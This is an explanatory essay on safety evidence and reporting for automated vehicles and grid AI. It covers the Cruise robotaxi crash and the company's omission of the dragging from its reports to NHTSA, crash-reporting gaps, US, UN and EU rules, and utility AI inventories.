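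The people who write a safety case usually want the system to pass. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that its safety case was full of errors, partly because those involved had assumed that an aircraft with a thirty-year flying record was safe anyway.

An independent auditor can help by choosing test cases the company has not seen, or by comparing the company's crash reports with its raw recordings. An audit that only checks whether staff followed company procedures is much weaker, because staff could follow every procedure while the car got worse.

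### What Cruise left out

The Cruise crash of October 2023 shows why it matters who controls the evidence. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), the company's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what was happening. But Cruise's crisis team did not work out until early the next morning that the car had dragged a pedestrian.

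According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA on a video call that morning and did not mention the dragging. They tried to show a video of the crash, but technical trouble kept the part with the dragging from playing. In the afternoon Cruise filed a written report that also left out the dragging, although the form asked for details of what happened after the crash. The company gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but did not correct the omission in a further report ten days after the crash.

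NHTSA says it discovered the omission by watching the video. Cruise agreed to pay the agency $1.5 million, on top of the criminal fine, and amended its reports on four other crashes. It also had to start reporting its mileage, traffic violations and any software updates likely to affect the driving. Newsday reports that California revoked Cruise's driverless licence and that the company recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update. By the end of 2024 Cruise was closing its robotaxi programme, according to Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*.

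People often describe this as a failure of disclosure more than of driving. That is a reasonable account of why the company got into so much trouble, since a human driver caused the first collision and the false report brought the criminal charge. But Koopman shows that the robotaxi also drove badly:

- It more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be out of the way in time.
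- Its camera recorded the other car hitting her almost three seconds before its own impact, but the software did not treat this as a danger.
- It could have avoided her completely by braking as soon as she entered its lane again.
- It began moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, while one of its cameras showed her legs.

The technical investigators Cruise commissioned conceded that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without finding out what had happened. Bailey's worry about machines without human motives seems justified in cases like this.

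The disclosure failure did the wider harm, because it kept these faults from the people who could take the cars off the road. It also shows why recordings are better evidence than written accounts, since the video showed the dragging that the company left out of its report.

### Crashes that nobody counts

Companies can also leave crashes out because they don't know about them. In its 2026 report on the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB concluded that the federal database of crashes involving partial automation is probably incomplete. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks after it happened. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when NTSB investigators contacted the company.

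Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total. Of the other carmakers, 17 reported 31 or fewer each, one reported 60 and one reported 99. Tesla's cars automatically send crash data to the company, which is how it learned of 83% of its incidents. Ford's system did not transmit whether an airbag had gone off.

Crash counts can easily depend more on how well companies detect crashes than on how safe their cars are. Suppose two carmakers each have 1,000 reportable crashes, and one learns of 90% of them while the other learns of 5%. The first will report 900 and the second 50, although their cars are equally safe. Tesla's cars may crash more often than others, but these counts can't show whether they do.

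Even when investigators know about a crash, they may lack data. The San Antonio car failed to save its BlueCruise data from the crash, and the Philadelphia car saved only two seconds from before the impact. Without Ford's help, the NTSB could not have determined whether BlueCruise was on in either car. US law doesn't require carmakers to record whether systems like BlueCruise are on. Since July 2024, the European Union has required all new passenger cars to record what their safety systems were doing in the 30 seconds before a crash.

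The NTSB first asked for such a rule in 2017. NHTSA planned to propose one but dropped the plan in 2025. The NTSB has now asked again, and also wants new Level 2 cars to notify their makers automatically after a serious crash.

### Vehicle rules in late 2026

The main US source of crash data is an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. The current version took effect on 16 June 2025, according to the Department of Transportation. It covers crashes in which the automation was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it.

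| Type of crash | Level 2 car | Driverless vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag goes off, or the vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needs towing, with none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
| Only lesser property damage | No report | Monthly report if damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the driverless vehicle did the hitting |

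Earlier versions also required reports when a Level 2 car needed towing. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises the change and argues that regulators should be strengthening the programme.

In May 2026 NHTSA asked the White House budget office to approve the reporting for another three years. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), it turns down requests to collect total mileage, near misses and independent verification. It describes the order as an early warning of possible defects, not a way to compare companies, and says verification would delay the reports. This is sensible for an early warning, since a quick allegation can be more useful than a confirmed report months later. But the public still lacks the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, and companies can still ask NHTSA to withhold details, a problem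 Hill and Parkinson also raise. NHTSA plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

The United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving. In July 2026 NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for one (Hunton, *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework*, 2026). It also exempted Zoox's robotaxi from parts of eight vehicle standards, on conditions that let the agency control how Zoox expands its operations. A month earlier it had withdrawn a proposed voluntary programme to evaluate automated vehicles and make their safety more transparent (Mondaq, *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The transport secretary has asked Congress to require safety management systems and national data sharing (Mondaq, *Green Lights And Red Flags*, 2026).

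The United Nations rules adopted on 24 June 2026 require more evidence. Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, let auditors examine how they manage safety, and keep monitoring the vehicles in use. The vehicles must record safety data and drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). This is a stricter standard than matching the average driver.

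The rules do not cover driver assistance, so they would not have applied to BlueCruise or Autopilot. Countries adopted them under two separate agreements, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under the first, a vehicle produced in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the second, which does not allow this. A UN official expected the rules to take effect in January 2027.

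The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in managing road traffic (traffic control, for example) or supplying electricity. Most of the Act does not apply directly to cars, which come under the EU's vehicle-approval rules. Makers of high-risk systems must keep logs, state how accurate the systems are and where they may fail, and design them so that people can oversee them. The Act also mentions the risk that overseers will rely on the output automatically.

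These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. Whether a utility must comply yet depends on the outcome of that proposal.

### Oversight of AI on power grids

Mondaq (2026) also advises companies that generate electricity and have European operations to check whether their systems count as high-risk under the AI Act. The Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. A program that warns of an overheating transformer would probably count as a safety component, but one that forecasts demand for buying electricity probably would not. A switching assistant such as GridOptions seems to fall in between.

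US regulators are still finding out how utilities use AI. Arizona's regulator has asked electric, gas and water utilities about its use in forecasting, procurement and planning, and has scheduled a workshop for October 2026. Mondaq reported in August that no other state had opened a formal inquiry and that none had issued guidance on AI in utility operations.

New York followed on 17 September. Its regulator gave utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies for it, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The regulator will then judge those policies against accepted frameworks for governing AI. The order defines AI as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. This definition could include ordinary statistical forecasts, so the lists may be long, but a narrow one would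 let utilities leave out whatever they preferred not to call AI.

The industry is also writing its own framework. EPRI (2026), a non-profit energy research organisation, announced SAFERai.power in August. The first five letters stand for safety, accountability, fairness, explainability and reliability. EPRI plans to produce a catalogue of risks and ways AI systems can fail, templates for suppliers and utilities to record their evidence, and an open-source tool for assessing each use. The completed templates could work much like a safety case.

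More than 25 organisations have joined, including large utilities, Microsoft, NVIDIA and NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid. They have the expertise, but many also sell or use the systems being assessed. The framework will be more convincing if outsiders can see the completed assessments, including those of systems that failed.

Regulators will find it harder to build a track record for grid software than for cars. A car crash leaves damage and often a police report, but a bad switching plan that an operator rejects leaves no record unless someone writes it down. Utilities could log every recommendation, whether the operator followed it, and what would have happened otherwise, according to a later simulation. Such a log would show how often the software's plans were wrong and how often operators noticed, while an inventory shows only that a utility uses AI to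 plan switching.
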